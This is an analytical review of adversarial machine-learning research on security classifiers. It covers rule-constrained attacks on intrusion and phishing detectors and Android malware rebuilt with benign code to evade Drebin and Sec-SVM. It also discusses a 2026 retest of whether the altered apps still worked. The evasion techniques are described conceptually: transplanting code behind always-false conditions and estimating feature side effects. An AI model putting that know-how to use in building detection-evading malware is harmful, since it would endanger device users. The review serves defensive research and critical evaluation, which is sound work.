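CaFA doesn't quite fit the distinction between repairing and searching. Its main search ignores the learned relations between features, and a solver fixes violations at the end, the same order of steps as in 2021. It succeeds because small changes to a few features rarely break a rule and light repairs usually leave the misclassification intact. Evidently, an attack that repairs its output can also do well if the repairs are light.

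Stricter rules would make evasion harder. Sheatsley and colleagues deliberately used the least restrictive rules their method could learn, to model the strongest attacker. Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of values but tolerate a few exceptions in the data. On the phishing data, CaFA's success fell as they added more of these constraints. The small drop in success of 12.4 points or less therefore applies to one permissive set of rules, and a more complete set might reduce success much more.

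### Traffic attacks with the rules built in

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* puts the rules directly into the optimisation. For a sample $x$ with true label $y$ (either +1 or −1) and a classifier whose score $f$ has the sign of the predicted label, it looks for the smallest change that satisfies

$$g(x+\delta) \le b \quad \text{and} \quad y \cdot f(x+\delta) < 0.$$

The first condition requires the vector to follow the domain rules, and the second requires the model to mislabel it. The algorithm, CAP, turns both conditions into penalties and increases the weight of any that remains unmet. Vectors may break rules during the search as long as the final vector follows them, so CAP can cross gaps between valid regions that the stepwise search could not.

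The researchers tested CAP on an intrusion dataset and on traffic from medical devices. They compared it with PGD, which ignores the rules, and with MoEvA2, an earlier attack that evolves a population of candidate vectors while accounting for the rules. Every attack had the same limit on total change, and a vector counted as a success only if it obeyed the rules and was misclassified.

| Attack | Intrusion dataset | Medical devices |
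|---|---|---|
| PGD, 300 steps | 2.2% | 12.6% |
| MoEvA2, 300 steps, small population | 63.4% | 95.2% |
| CAP, 300 steps | 83.8% | 97.8% |
| MoEvA2, 625 steps, large population | 95.6% | 97.0% |
| CAP, 625 steps | 94.4% | 97.4% |

The 2.2% result for PGD doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the published comparison doesn't separate PGD vectors that fooled the classifier but broke a rule from those that never fooled it. The table does show that the rules give little protection against the better attacks. The highest success rates on the two datasets are 95.6% and 97.8%, so the rules can have lowered the achievable rate by at most 4.4 and 2.2 points, respectively.

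Giving MoEvA2 a larger search budget, with more steps and a larger population, raised its success on the intrusion dataset from 63.4% to 95.6% under the same rules and size limit. If the researchers had stopped at the smaller budget and had no CAP result for comparison, the rules would have appeared to protect more than a third of the samples.

CAP also has a universal version, which looks for one change that works on every sample. Its success rate was 58.3% on the intrusion dataset and 75.4% on the medical devices, compared with 4.4% and 0% for a universal attack that ignores the rules. However, all 3,000 test samples in each case were normal traffic, so every success was a false alarm rather than an evasion.

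### Valid vectors without traffic

None of these traffic experiments produced actual packets. Sheatsley and colleagues note that intrusion datasets may lack the original packet recordings, which can make it impossible to rebuild an altered flow and see what it does. Instead, they kept each feature within the range observed for the sample's original class. Under this check, which ignores how feature values combine, an altered traffic flood had to keep a packet rate within the range seen in real floods.

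The 2020 attack's main experiment had no comparable check. Changing a flow from TFTP over UDP to FTP over TCP satisfies the protocol rules, but an exploit for a flaw in a TFTP server won't work if the attacker connects to an FTP server instead. The attacker also can't fully control some other features, because they summarise recent connections to the same host, which may include other people's. So the 95% is a rate for vectors that follow the protocol rules, whether or not an intruder could send the corresponding traffic.

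Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested their phishing attack on real pages. They collected 11 phishing pages that their detector caught, then edited the addresses and source code by hand, using the altered vectors as a guide. With the best version of their attack, about 55% of the pages, presumably six of the 11, could be built and evaded the detector. The researchers report that these pages looked the same as before. With so few pages, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 28% to 79%.

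At this last step, the researchers could not build more pages from the attack that used learned denial constraints than from one that simply changed as few features as possible. The constraints captured coarse facts, for example that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler dependencies between the proportions of different kinds of link.

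## Android malware rebuilt with benign code, and its side effects

A feature-space study can also make attackers look weaker than they are. This happened with Sec-SVM, an Android malware detector designed so that an attacker must change many features to evade it. Its developers treated the need for many changes as a sign of robustness. Pierazzi and colleagues then copied code from benign apps into real malware, and every altered app they managed to build evaded the detector. The copied code also added side-effect features, but the experiment mainly shows that the number of required changes is a weak measure of robustness.

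### How the two detectors score an app

Sec-SVM is a hardened version of Drebin, which describes an app by a list of ones and zeros marking the components it contains. Besides permissions and web addresses, these include background services and activities (roughly, the screens a user sees). A linear support vector machine (SVM) learns a weight $w_i$ for each feature and a constant $b$, then adds up the weights of the features present:

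$$h(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

Drebin labels an app malware if its score is above 0. Pierazzi and colleagues chose Drebin because earlier work had found that, although simple, it matched the best Android detectors if retrained often.

The simplicity also helps an attacker who knows the weights. An SVM of this kind tends to rely heavily on a few features. If a malicious app scores +5.5 and some absent feature has a weight of −6, adding that one feature evades detection.

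Sec-SVM removes such shortcuts by capping the weights. Whenever a weight grows beyond a maximum size $k$ during training, the training procedure cuts it back to $k$, so the model has to spread its weight over more features. An attacker who can only add features then needs

$$n > \frac{h(x)}{k}$$

of them. In Pierazzi and colleagues' version, $k$ is 0.25 according to the main text and 0.2 according to the appendix. At 0.25, the app that scores +5.5 needs at least 23 added features, even if every one of them has the most benign weight possible. At 0.2 it needs at least 28.

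Even without an attack, the capped detector, Sec-SVM, missed about three times as much malware as the ordinary SVM. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, the ordinary SVM caught 5,330 (90%) and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69%). This happened even though Pierazzi and colleagues allowed Sec-SVM to lose at most 2% of its area under the curve, which measures how reliably a detector scores malware above benign apps. They attribute the drop in performance partly to the defence and partly to their training software, which converged less well than the standard software. Some of the missed malware may also be due to the threshold, since a detector can rank apps well and still place its cut-off too high.

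### What a feature count leaves out

Sec-SVM's developers had measured an attacker's effort by the size of the change to the feature vector, which for a vector of ones and zeros is the number of features changed. The cap works well by this measure. Grosse and colleagues allowed at most 20 feature changes in their Android study. Under that limit, with $k$ at 0.25, no app that scores 5 or more can evade detection.

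The arithmetic is right, but it measures robustness only if each extra feature takes the attacker more effort. Adding 50 components one at a time may well be much harder than adding five, but an attacker who copies in software that contains 30 components gets 30 features for roughly the effort of adding one.

The number of changes an attacker can make therefore depends on the tool. Pierazzi and colleagues report that evading Sec-SVM took more than 50 changes on average. They contrast this with an earlier attack by Yang and colleagues, which also used automated transplantation but added and modified code within the same program. That attack broke most of the apps it altered, on average after ten or more modifications. For that tool, the number of features to change would have been a fairly good guide to the difficulty of evasion, and Sec-SVM would probably have resisted the attack. Sec-SVM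 was robust only as long as nobody built a tool that could make many more changes without breaking the app.

### Copying benign code into malware

Pierazzi and colleagues used 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. An app counted as benign if no product flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They discarded the most ambiguous apps, those with one to three detections.

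The researchers trained the detectors on a random 66% of the apps and tested them on the rest. A split by date would have been closer to how detectors are used in practice, but malware changes over time, and the researchers wanted to be sure that any evasion came from their attack rather than from those changes. They used only one split because running all the configurations took about a month. The results assume an attacker who knows the training data, the features, the type of model and its weights.

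The attack only adds code. It puts this code behind conditions that are always false, so the code should never run and the malicious part should behave as before. Drebin still counts the new components because it never runs the app. For every altered app, the researchers checked that a standard code optimiser had not deleted the addition as useless. They also installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, but this smoke test left much unchecked, and Scano and colleagues later found that apps rebuilt this way failed at runtime.

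Each detector was attacked at two strengths. The low-confidence attack stopped once the malware's score fell below 0. The high-confidence attack continued until the score reached a quartile of the scores of real benign apps, so the malware scored about the same as many ordinary apps.

### How side effects entered the search

Copied code brings other features along with the wanted one, and Pierazzi and colleagues estimated these side effects before running any attacks. For each of the 500 features with the most benign weights, they aimed to collect five pieces of code from benign apps. They inserted each piece into a nearly empty app of their own and recorded which features appeared. The resulting vector, $r_j$ for piece $j$, contains the wanted feature and its side effects.

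They discarded the piece if the whole vector scored as malicious. Suppose the wanted feature has a weight of −0.25. If the side effects total +0.10, the piece scores −0.15, ignoring the constant $b$, and they keep it. At a total of +0.40, it scores +0.15 and they discard it. At a total of −0.15, it scores −0.40, and the search ranks it above a piece with no side effects.

The value of a piece also depends on the malware that receives it. A feature is either present or absent, so a component that the malware already contains adds nothing to the score. The search allows for this by counting only the features that are new to the malware $x$:

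$$d_j = r_j \wedge \neg x.$$

It then ranks the pieces by the score of $d_j$ and selects them in order until the predicted total is low enough. It builds the app only after this selection, adding all the chosen pieces at once, and then runs the detector on the result.

This probably explains why the low-confidence attacks worked as well as the high-confidence ones. A vector that stops just past the decision boundary is normally the most exposed to side effects. Here the prediction already included an estimate of those effects, so the main remaining uncertainty was how the copied code would interact with its particular host. A rough estimate from an empty app was enough, and the table of effects that Scano and colleagues later proposed extends this idea.

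The attack may add more features than it needs to, so its feature counts don't establish the minimum required. The search ranks the pieces once, against the original malware, and doesn't rank them again as it adds them. If two pieces share a benign side effect, both get credit for it, although the second adds nothing. The first filter can also discard useful code. The piece with side effects worth +0.40 would lower the score by the full 0.25 in malware that already contained those components, but the researchers had judged it in an app that didn't.

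Some side effects mattered for plausibility even when they didn't hurt the attack's score. In preliminary tests, the attack tended to add too many permissions, which could have made the malware look suspicious to a person. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore let each piece of code add at most one new permission, and none that the Android documentation lists as dangerous.

Side effects also seem to come from transplanting code more than from changing software in general. Pierazzi and colleagues compared 11 attacks on images, audio, text, documents and programs. They list clear side effects for three, one on JavaScript and two on Android, all of which transplant code. They list zero or almost zero side effects for the other eight, which include attacks on PDF files and Windows programs.

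### Success over every attempted app

The researchers' 100% success rate excludes apps on which FlowDroid, the program-analysis software that did the transplanting, raised an error. The appendix gives the shares of apps processed without errors, and the table converts them into approximate counts.

| | SVM, low confidence | SVM, high confidence | Sec-SVM, low confidence | Sec-SVM, high confidence |
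|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware caught before the attack | 5,330 | 5,330 | 4,108 | 4,108 |
| Failed to build | 560 | 800 | 805 | 1,097 |
| Built and evaded | 4,770 | 4,530 | 3,303 | 3,011 |
| Success among built apps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success among all attempted apps | 89.5% | 85.0% | 80.4% | 73.3% |
| Share of all 5,952 malicious apps missed after the attack | 90.6% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 81.6% |

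Across the four configurations, about 83% of attempts produced an evading app. With so many attempts, chance has little effect on the estimate, but how the failures are counted matters. If a better tool could have rebuilt all the failed apps and they had all evaded, the true rate would be 100% in every configuration. If none of them could ever evade, the true rate would equal the rate over all attempted apps.

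Pierazzi and colleagues view the errors as bugs in a research prototype, and their examples support this. One error prevented the tool from writing large apps for older versions of Android, another came from a third-party component that edits an app's list of declared contents, and a third caused the tool to include system libraries by mistake.

The errors affected 10.5% of apps in the easiest of the four configurations and 26.7% in the hardest. At equal confidence, they were almost twice as common against Sec-SVM as against the ordinary SVM. Copying more code creates more chances to trigger a bug, and the bug with large apps would become more likely as the app grew. Sec-SVM may therefore have made the attack somewhat harder to carry out with this tool. The two groups of malware also differ, so part of the increase could come from the apps themselves.

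The last row of the table adds the malware that each detector missed before any attack. At low confidence, Sec-SVM misses 86.5% of the malicious apps in total, compared with 90.6% for the ordinary SVM. The attack success rate is nine percentage points lower against Sec-SVM, but Sec-SVM also detects less malware to begin with, which offsets more than half of that advantage. All the malware that either detector still catches is malware that FlowDroid failed to rebuild.

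### Whether more features meant more work

Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that measuring effort by the number of changed features "*overestimates* the robustness of the defense". They kept the 10,000 most useful features and graphed the number added to each app as four distributions. As expected, the attack added more features against Sec-SVM, but every app that was built still evaded detection.

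To check how much those additional features changed the apps, the researchers compared the altered malware with benign apps on several summary statistics. In all four configurations, the great majority of altered apps fell within the range that covers 99.7% of benign apps. Evading Sec-SVM pushed the statistics towards the upper end of that range, but the researchers saw little difference from the results for the ordinary SVM. They inferred that a larger change in the feature vector does not necessarily mean a larger change in the app.

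Falling within that range is a lenient test, because an app can be larger than nearly every benign app and still pass. The researchers call the comparison qualitative, and it does not show that a second detector looking for unusual apps would miss the altered ones. It is still some evidence that apps don't have to be enormous to evade Sec-SVM.

The attack also took little time. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes), and searching for suitable pieces took almost no time. Once the process is automated, it mainly uses computing time, so it hardly matters to the attacker whether it takes 20 features or 100. The higher rate of build failures against Sec-SVM is the clearest sign in the results that the extra features made the attack harder in practice.

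### Side effects and the feature budget

Pierazzi and colleagues did not measure whether side effects made the real attack stronger than feature-space studies had predicted. They report the total number of features added, without separating wanted features from side effects, and they do not compare each app's final score with the score it would have had without side effects.

The side effects of the pieces used in the attack probably leaned towards benign because of how the pieces were selected. The procedure discarded pieces whose side effects outweighed the wanted feature and ranked the rest by total value, so benign side effects moved a piece up the list. But a piece with side effects typical of malware could stay in the collection if the wanted feature was worth more. Even if the chosen side effects leaned towards benign on average, that would reflect the selection and would not show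 that copied code naturally makes malware look harmless. The researchers warn that the code around a benign feature may contain many features typical of malware.

The results show that after the search had removed the worst side effects, those that remained did not stop any built app from evading detection. Side effects may still have reduced the margin of some apps, forced the attack to add more code, or contributed to the build failures, so the results do not show that they were harmless.

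The evidence about the feature budget is much better, and it doesn't depend on whether the side effects raised or lowered the score. The malware that scores +5.5 against a detector with $k = 0.25$ needs at least 23 feature changes to evade it, so it would be counted as unable to evade detection in a study that allows only 20. Now suppose a real attacker copies in non-overlapping pieces of code that each add six new features: one wanted feature with a weight of −0.25 and five side effects.

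| Total weight of the five side effects | Change in score per piece | Pieces needed | Features added | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 (helpful) | −0.40 | 14 | 84 | −0.10 |
| 0 (neutral) | −0.25 | 23 | 138 | −0.25 |
| +0.10 (harmful) | −0.15 | 37 | 222 | −0.05 |

The attack succeeds in every row, even when side effects hinder it, so the 20-feature limit understates what the attacker can do. Harmful side effects raise the number of pieces of benign code from 23 to 37. That increase matters if each piece takes an hour of manual work or often breaks the app, but very little if software inserts them all in two minutes.

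We can't tell from the experiment how large the underestimate was. To measure it, Pierazzi and colleagues would have had to run a feature-space attack on the same apps with a limit of 10, 20 or 50 features and report how many evaded detection at each limit. A low limit could have produced almost any evasion rate, depending on how far each app's score was above 0.

With no limit on the number of features, the feature-space result would not have been an underestimate. Every rebuilt app that evaded detection has a feature vector that an attack restricted to adding features could have found, so a thorough search would have succeeded on 100% of the built apps, as the real attack did. Over all attempted apps, it could have overstated the real rate by at most 10.5 percentage points in the easiest configuration and 26.7 in the hardest, and only because some apps failed to build. For the same detector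 and malware, feature-space results can therefore be too low or slightly too high, depending on the limit the researcher chose.

Side effects could not help an attacker who only adds code against a monotonic classifier, in which adding a feature can never lower the malicious score. The attack would fail however many features it added. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that such classifiers need careful manual selection of features. In a test on Windows malware by Incer and colleagues, monotonic classifiers also produced many false alarms and lowered detection by an average of 13%. An attacker might also get around them by inserting a small amount of malicious code into a benign app. Pierazzi and colleagues left this approach for future work because they had no dataset that marked the malicious lines.

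### The extended version

A longer version of the study appeared in a journal five years after the conference paper. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* used 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018 instead of about 170,000 from 2017 and 2018, and again concluded that evading both the standard detector and its hardened version is feasible in practice. Both datasets cover 2018 and may share apps, so the second result is not a fully independent replication, but it suggests that the first did not depend on one particular set of apps.

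The extended version reports that producing an evading app takes "a few minutes", a slightly weaker claim than the original's average of less than two minutes. Either figure is low enough to support the researchers' point that an attacker could produce such apps by the thousand. Cortellazzi and colleagues also replace robustness to preprocessing with the absence of artifacts in the list of problem-space constraints, which shifts the emphasis to whether an altered app contains traces that would reveal the manipulation.

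The main addition is a set of experiments on adversarial training, in which a detector is trained on altered malware as well as ordinary samples. Sec-SVM caps the weights, which makes every feature less useful to an attacker, whereas adversarial training targets the changes that attackers are expected to make. If copied code tends to bring the same side effects with it, a detector trained on rebuilt apps could in principle learn to recognise the combination, which would be absent from edited vectors.

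Whether adversarial training on realizable examples helps in practice seems to depend on the detector. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) found that, for Android malware, realizable examples "offer only conditional robustness benefits". Whether the training worked depended critically on the type of model and the structure of the feature space.

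## The 2026 retest of Android attacks for working apps

In June 2026, Scano and colleagues retested the transplantation attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, along with two others, to see whether the altered malware still worked as before. The released code for the transplantation attack produced almost no apps, and after two repairs only 32 of 50 altered apps passed the strictest test. However, Scano and colleagues' own attack, DroidBreaker, evaded detection with as few feature changes as an attack that changes only feature vectors, and 46 of its 50 tested apps passed.

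### What each test checks

Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier Android attacks and found that the developers of two had checked only that the altered apps could be repackaged. Most of the other developers had also installed or opened some apps, often by hand and in small numbers. None had compared the functions an app called before and after the attack.

The retest had three levels. The first, a smoke test, checked only that the app built and installed. In the second, a program opened the app on a phone and worked through its screens in a set order. The app failed if Android logged a fatal error. In the third, the researchers ran the original and altered apps in the same way while monitoring software recorded their API calls, which are calls to functions that Android provides for tasks such as storing data or using the network. The altered app passed only if it called every monitored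 function that the original called. This test did not record system calls, which go to the core of the operating system.

For each attack, the researchers applied the smoke test to up to 100 apps and the other two tests to a random 50. Each pair of apps ran for four minutes on a real phone, because some malware behaves differently when it detects an emulator.

Passing the third test doesn't prove the malware still works. As published, the test checks which functions an app called but not in what order or with what data, so an app that sent stolen messages to the wrong address would pass. If the malicious code never ran during those four minutes, the test didn't cover it.

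A failure isn't conclusive either, because an unaltered app might make different calls on two runs, for example if a server answered only once. The researchers do not report running each original twice to see how often this happened. But only four of DroidBreaker's 50 apps failed, so variation between runs probably can't explain many more failures than that for another attack on similar apps.

### The transplantation attack before and after repairs

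The first part of the retest gave the attacker full knowledge of Drebin or Sec-SVM, the version of Drebin with capped weights. The researchers used 100 malicious apps from 2018 that the detectors had caught, excluding any whose developers had packed the code to hide it. The table gives the results for Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, DroidBreaker, and ADE, the attack from Li and Li's *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020).

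| Attack | Builds and installs | Runs without a fatal error | Makes the original's monitored calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

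The "4 of 4" in the first row leaves out nearly all of the attempts, because the attack with the original code built only 4 apps out of 100 for Drebin. It built none for Sec-SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues had reported that their tool ran without errors on 89.5% of apps for Drebin and 80.4% for Sec-SVM. The choice of apps is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The retest found that the attack's stability depended heavily on the combination of software versions. Even after Scano and colleagues had asked the original researchers for help, the attack worked best with very old Android build tools.

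A minor change fixed the first fault, a mismatch between the always-false condition that guards the copied code and the software that inserts it. The attack then evaded both detectors every time, and all 100 sampled apps installed, but none of the 50 tested apps ran. Checking only installation would have given a success rate of 100% instead of 0%.

The apps failed at startup because FlowDroid had also copied in stand-ins for some of Android's own classes. These stand-ins had an invalid setting, so Android did not load them. After the researchers removed the unnecessary classes, all 50 apps ran.

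The paper gives two different counts of the apps that then passed the strictest test, 32 of 50 in the results table and 38 in the accompanying text. Nothing else in the paper settles which is right. If 32 is correct, the attack's 95% interval for the share of working apps is about 50% to 76%, clearly below DroidBreaker's 81% to 97%. If 38 is correct, the interval is about 63% to 86%, which overlaps DroidBreaker's and makes chance a more plausible explanation for the gap.

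The copied code never runs, but the app must still evaluate the condition that guards it. Scano and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to these added conditions, which they say can prevent some of the original calls, but they do not trace individual failures to them.

The first repair supports Pierazzi and colleagues' argument for leaving out the apps that failed to build. Before one small change, the attack produced almost no finished apps. After it, the attack evaded detection every time, including against Sec-SVM. This is good evidence that build failures of this kind can come from bugs, although the retest left out packed apps, which may be harder to rebuild.

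It is harder to explain why none of the apps ran before the second repair, since Pierazzi and colleagues had installed and started theirs on an emulator. An older version of Android might have tolerated the invalid setting, or older tools might not have produced it. The retest used a phone with Android 11, which came out after the original experiment, and its report includes no run on the original emulator. The 0 of 50 result therefore shows that the released code, with one repair, produced broken apps in the retest, but not that the original apps never started.

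### Features planned and features added

In the retest, Scano and colleagues also checked the older attack's advance estimate of its side effects against the features in the finished app.

| Detector | Feature changes estimated | Feature changes found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 5.0 | 20.7 | 15.7 |
| Sec-SVM | 13.3 | 26.6 | 13.3 |

The attack changed about four times as many features as estimated against Drebin and twice as many against Sec-SVM. The surplus was similar in absolute terms, even though the attack planned more than twice as many changes against Sec-SVM. This would make sense if most of the unplanned features came from a common set of dependencies that FlowDroid adds to almost any app, however much code the attack copies.

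Scano and colleagues explain that the estimate covers the copied code but not the dependencies that FlowDroid brings in with it. This is slightly puzzling, because the trial insertions into a nearly empty app should have revealed any dependency that FlowDroid always adds. Scano and colleagues don't explain why the trial insertions missed these dependencies.

Despite the underestimate, the repaired attack evaded detection every time. The retest used the low-confidence setting, and Sec-SVM's weights are all small, so the predicted margin against it should usually be narrow. If the 13 or so unplanned features had pushed scores strongly towards malware, some apps should have ended up above 0 again. The combined effect of those features was therefore probably close to neutral or somewhat benign, unless the code added more pieces after a failure. Scores before and after transplantation would show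 which explanation is right, but the paper gives only the number of features.

The older attack changed an average of 913.5 components per app and increased the app's size by nearly 24%, but it changed fewer than 27 of the features the detectors used. One likely reason is that both detectors used only the 10,000 features the researchers had selected, so most of the added components had no effect on the score.

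### ADE and the apps that evaded without running

The ADE attack can hide components as well as add them, so it should need fewer changes than transplantation. Scano and colleagues could not get the attack's code to produce any working packages from the 2018 apps. They judged that fixing the code would mean rewriting much of it, so they tested 50 altered apps that Li and Li had released. Thirty crashed, 12 ran but did not make all the monitored calls that the originals made, and 8 passed.

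The crashes came from incomplete edits. For example, the tool sometimes renamed a component in one place but not in another, so the app looked for a component that no longer existed. It also declared new components without adding the code for them.

Li and Li had seen signs of the problem themselves. They checked 10 of the 800 altered apps they had submitted to VirusTotal, but excluded two whose original versions would not run on their emulator. Of the other eight altered versions, three ran, two installed but would not run, and three would not install. They concluded that preserving malicious function needed more research.

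The original check's three out of eight (38%) is close to the retest's result, in which 20 of 50 apps (40%) ran without a fatal error. The match is partly luck, because the first sample was tiny. Installation failed for three of the eight apps in the original check but for none of the 100 in the retest. The released apps may be a more favourable selection, in which case 8 of 50 could overstate how often the attack produces working malware.

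*Adversarial Deep Ensemble* reported much stronger headline results. Several of its attacks on feature vectors cut an undefended neural network's detection of malware from 96.6% to 0%. Far fewer of VirusTotal's scanners flagged the rebuilt apps than the originals, although no rebuilt app evaded all of them. Some of the rebuilt apps could not run, so a scanner that did not flag one of these had not missed a working threat.

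Rebuilding an app can lower the number of VirusTotal scanners that flag it even without an attack, because the rebuilt file needs a new digital signature. Scano and colleagues measured this effect by re-signing apps with no other change, a control that the older study lacked. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original apps, 22% flagged the re-signed apps, and 13% flagged the apps after the DroidBreaker attack. The new signature alone could therefore account for about a third of the 14-point drop.

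An earlier experiment by another group found an even greater contrast between evasion and function. *Evasion Is Not Enough*, by Berger, Hajaj and Dvir, reported that their attack on Drebin reduced the detection rate by 12%, but the share of altered apps that still worked fell by 72%. With a loss of function that large, some or even all of the newly evading apps could have been broken.

### How 84% became 48%

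The second part of the retest assumed an attacker who can submit apps to the detector and see its score, but does not know how the detector works. The comparison was with AdvDroidZero, a 2023 attack by He and colleagues that also copies components from benign apps. Each attack could make up to 40 queries. Besides Drebin and Sec-SVM, the researchers tested APIGraph and MaMaDroid, two detectors that focus on how an app uses Android's functions. They attacked 100 apps from 2018 and 100 from 2020 to 2022, but left MaMaDroid out of the newer set because it performed poorly on those apps even without an attack.

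AdvDroidZero evaded Drebin with 84% of the 2018 apps. Scano and colleagues ran their strictest test on 50 of its altered apps, and 28 passed. They then multiplied the two rates:

$$84\% \times \frac{28}{50} \approx 47\%.$$

They report 48%. Most of their other corrected figures fit a multiplier of about 57%, so they may have used the unrounded average over the two sets of apps instead of 28. The table gives the published rates for both attacks after 40 queries.

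| Apps and detector | AdvDroidZero, raw | AdvDroidZero, estimated working | DroidBreaker, raw | DroidBreaker, estimated working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Drebin | 84% | 48% | 94% | 86% |
| 2018, Sec-SVM | 89% | 51% | 96% | 88% |
| 2018, APIGraph | 70% | 40% | 95% | 87% |
| 2018, MaMaDroid | 93% | 53% | 100% | 92% |
| 2020–2022, Drebin | 31% | 18% | 96% | 88% |
| 2020–2022, Sec-SVM | 33% | 19% | 95% | 87% |
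| 2020–2022, APIGraph | 30% | 17% | 85% | 78% |

The correction changes how the attacks compare as well as their rates. Against Drebin on the 2018 apps, it widens DroidBreaker's lead from 10 percentage points to 38.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that evasion and function are independent, which they may not be. If 84 of 100 altered apps evade and 56 work, the share that do both could be anywhere from 40% to 56%. It is 56% if every working app evades, and 40% if all 16 apps that fail to evade are working ones. Independence gives 47%. The two could plausibly be linked, because an app that needs more changes before it evades has more opportunities to break. Counting the apps that passed both tests would have avoided the assumption.

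The researchers drew the tested apps from those generated against all the detectors. If that pool contained only evading apps, the 56% is already the functional rate among apps that evade, and the problem above does not arise. But the correction would still assume one functional rate for every detector and both sets of apps. AdvDroidZero made an average of 3,817 modifications to the 2018 apps and 9,317 to the newer ones, so the newer ones may well have broken more often. If the functional rate were 70% for the older apps and 42% for the newer ones, the average would still be 56%, but the estimates for Drebin would be 59% and 13% instead of 47% and 17%.

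AdvDroidZero also failed to build many apps, producing an average of only 66 out of 100. The paper doesn't state whether the 50 apps in the runtime tests all came from those 66. They almost certainly did, because 42 of the 50 ran, and a random half of all 100 attempts would have contained only about 33 finished apps. The multiplication is then right as long as the 84% counts only finished apps as successes, which seems likely because the attacker queries the detector with modified apps. If the 84% included apps that AdvDroidZero failed to build, the estimate would fall to about 31%.

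### DroidBreaker against the feature-space baseline

Earlier attacks had succeeded less often on real apps than the published rates implied, but DroidBreaker showed no such shortfall, at least when the attacker knew the detector's weights. For comparison, Scano and colleagues ran a feature-space attack that adds or hides individual features without side effects. This gives a lower limit on the number of changes any attack needs.

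DroidBreaker, which builds real apps, and the attack that only edits feature vectors both evaded Drebin and Sec-SVM every time. Both needed an average of 1.0 feature changes for Drebin and 6.2 for Sec-SVM, so building a real app took no more feature changes than editing the vector. On the strictest test, 92% of DroidBreaker's apps still worked. For this attack and these detectors, the feature-space rate of 100% therefore overstated realizable success by about 8 percentage points, with a range of 3 to 19 because the sample was small.

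Even those 8 points may be slightly too many. Two of the four failures occurred because the monitoring software could not reconstruct the full record of calls, and the apps themselves may have worked. The other two apps had protections against repackaging and broke even when the researchers took them apart and rebuilt them unchanged. Scano and colleagues describe these failures as unrelated to their attack. An attacker using the same tools would still end up with two broken apps, so it is reasonable to count those two as failures.

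DroidBreaker kept most apps working because it made small changes and, before starting its search, discarded any that stopped the app from building. It modified an average of 8.6 components per app and increased app size by 0.17%. It could also use the table of side effects described earlier to choose changes by their net effect on the score.

The match with the feature-space baseline depends on full knowledge of the detector. When DroidBreaker could only query the detector, it modified more than 300 components per app on average, which was no longer close to the minimum number of changes. The apps still worked as well as before, with 46 of 50 passing again.

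Sec-SVM also seems to have been easier to evade in the retest than in the original study. Pierazzi and colleagues reported that evading it took more than 50 feature changes on average, but the repaired version of their attack needed 26.6 in the retest. The two versions of Sec-SVM were trained on different apps and may have had different caps on their weights, so the 6.2 changes that DroidBreaker needed can be compared with the 26.6 but not with the original 50-plus.

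The attacks didn't work under the same constraints, either. Unlike Pierazzi and colleagues, Scano and colleagues don't require changes to survive preprocessing or look plausible. They argue that no machine-learning malware detector currently removes such changes before classification, and that nobody has tested with human analysts whether transplanted code looks natural. Both are fair points about current practice. But Pierazzi and colleagues put elaborate conditions around their copied code so that a program analyser could not recognise it as dead and delete it, and Scano and colleagues attribute the missing calls to those conditions. DroidBreaker may keep more apps working partly because it accepts changes that a detector could remove more easily. Scano and colleagues say they could harden their changes in a similar way, but they report no test of how many apps would still work.

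### Repairs by a competitor

Scano and colleagues compared older attacks with their own, but they gave the older attacks different amounts of help. They repaired Pierazzi and colleagues' code twice, tested ADE through apps its developers had released, and ran AdvDroidZero as published. The repairs took Pierazzi and colleagues' attack from 0 working apps to 32 of 50. AdvDroidZero's failures included missing classes and forbidden access to parts of the app, and some of those might be just as easy to fix. Its 56% result applies to the released software, and a better implementation of the same idea could score higher.

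Nothing suggests that the researchers deliberately made the older attacks look worse. They contacted Pierazzi and colleagues, disclosed what they had changed, and reported the improvement from each repair. Still, a competitor has less reason than the original developers to look for a third repair.

The retest covers only three of the ten earlier attacks in the review. The code for two others was available, but the researchers rejected one after inspecting it and did not report a runtime test of the other. Their claim that earlier work "systematically overestimates" attack success is therefore broader than their measurements. They also judge, qualitatively, that five of the ten attacks have a high functional rate. These five attacks make small changes to a few kinds of component, and the researchers criticise them mainly for being ineffective against varied detectors.

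No reply or independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The extended version by Cortellazzi and colleagues predates the retest, so it does not address these findings. The retest cites the original conference paper, not the extended version, so it is unclear whether any later code has the same faults. Scano and colleagues list their attack and functionality test as publicly available, so another group could run each original app twice to measure how often the strictest test fails an unaltered app. Running the older attack with its original software and emulator would show how much of the initial failure came from the age of the tools.

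## Windows executables: summary features compared with raw bytes

Unlike Drebin, some Windows detectors reduce a file to thousands of statistics, and one edit can change hundreds of them. Others read the file's bytes directly, so an attacker can often write the intended input into the file. Feature-space results should therefore carry over to real files much better for detectors that read bytes, although attack success also depends on the detector's training data. In one experiment on such detectors, the same attack with the same number of added bytes succeeded on 1% or 71% of files, depending on that data.

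### One edit and many features

The best-known summary features come from EMBER, a public dataset of about 1.1 million Windows files. *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2024) tests LGBM, which combines many decision trees and uses 2,381 of these features. The features include how often each byte value occurs, which functions a program imports, and properties of its headers and sections.

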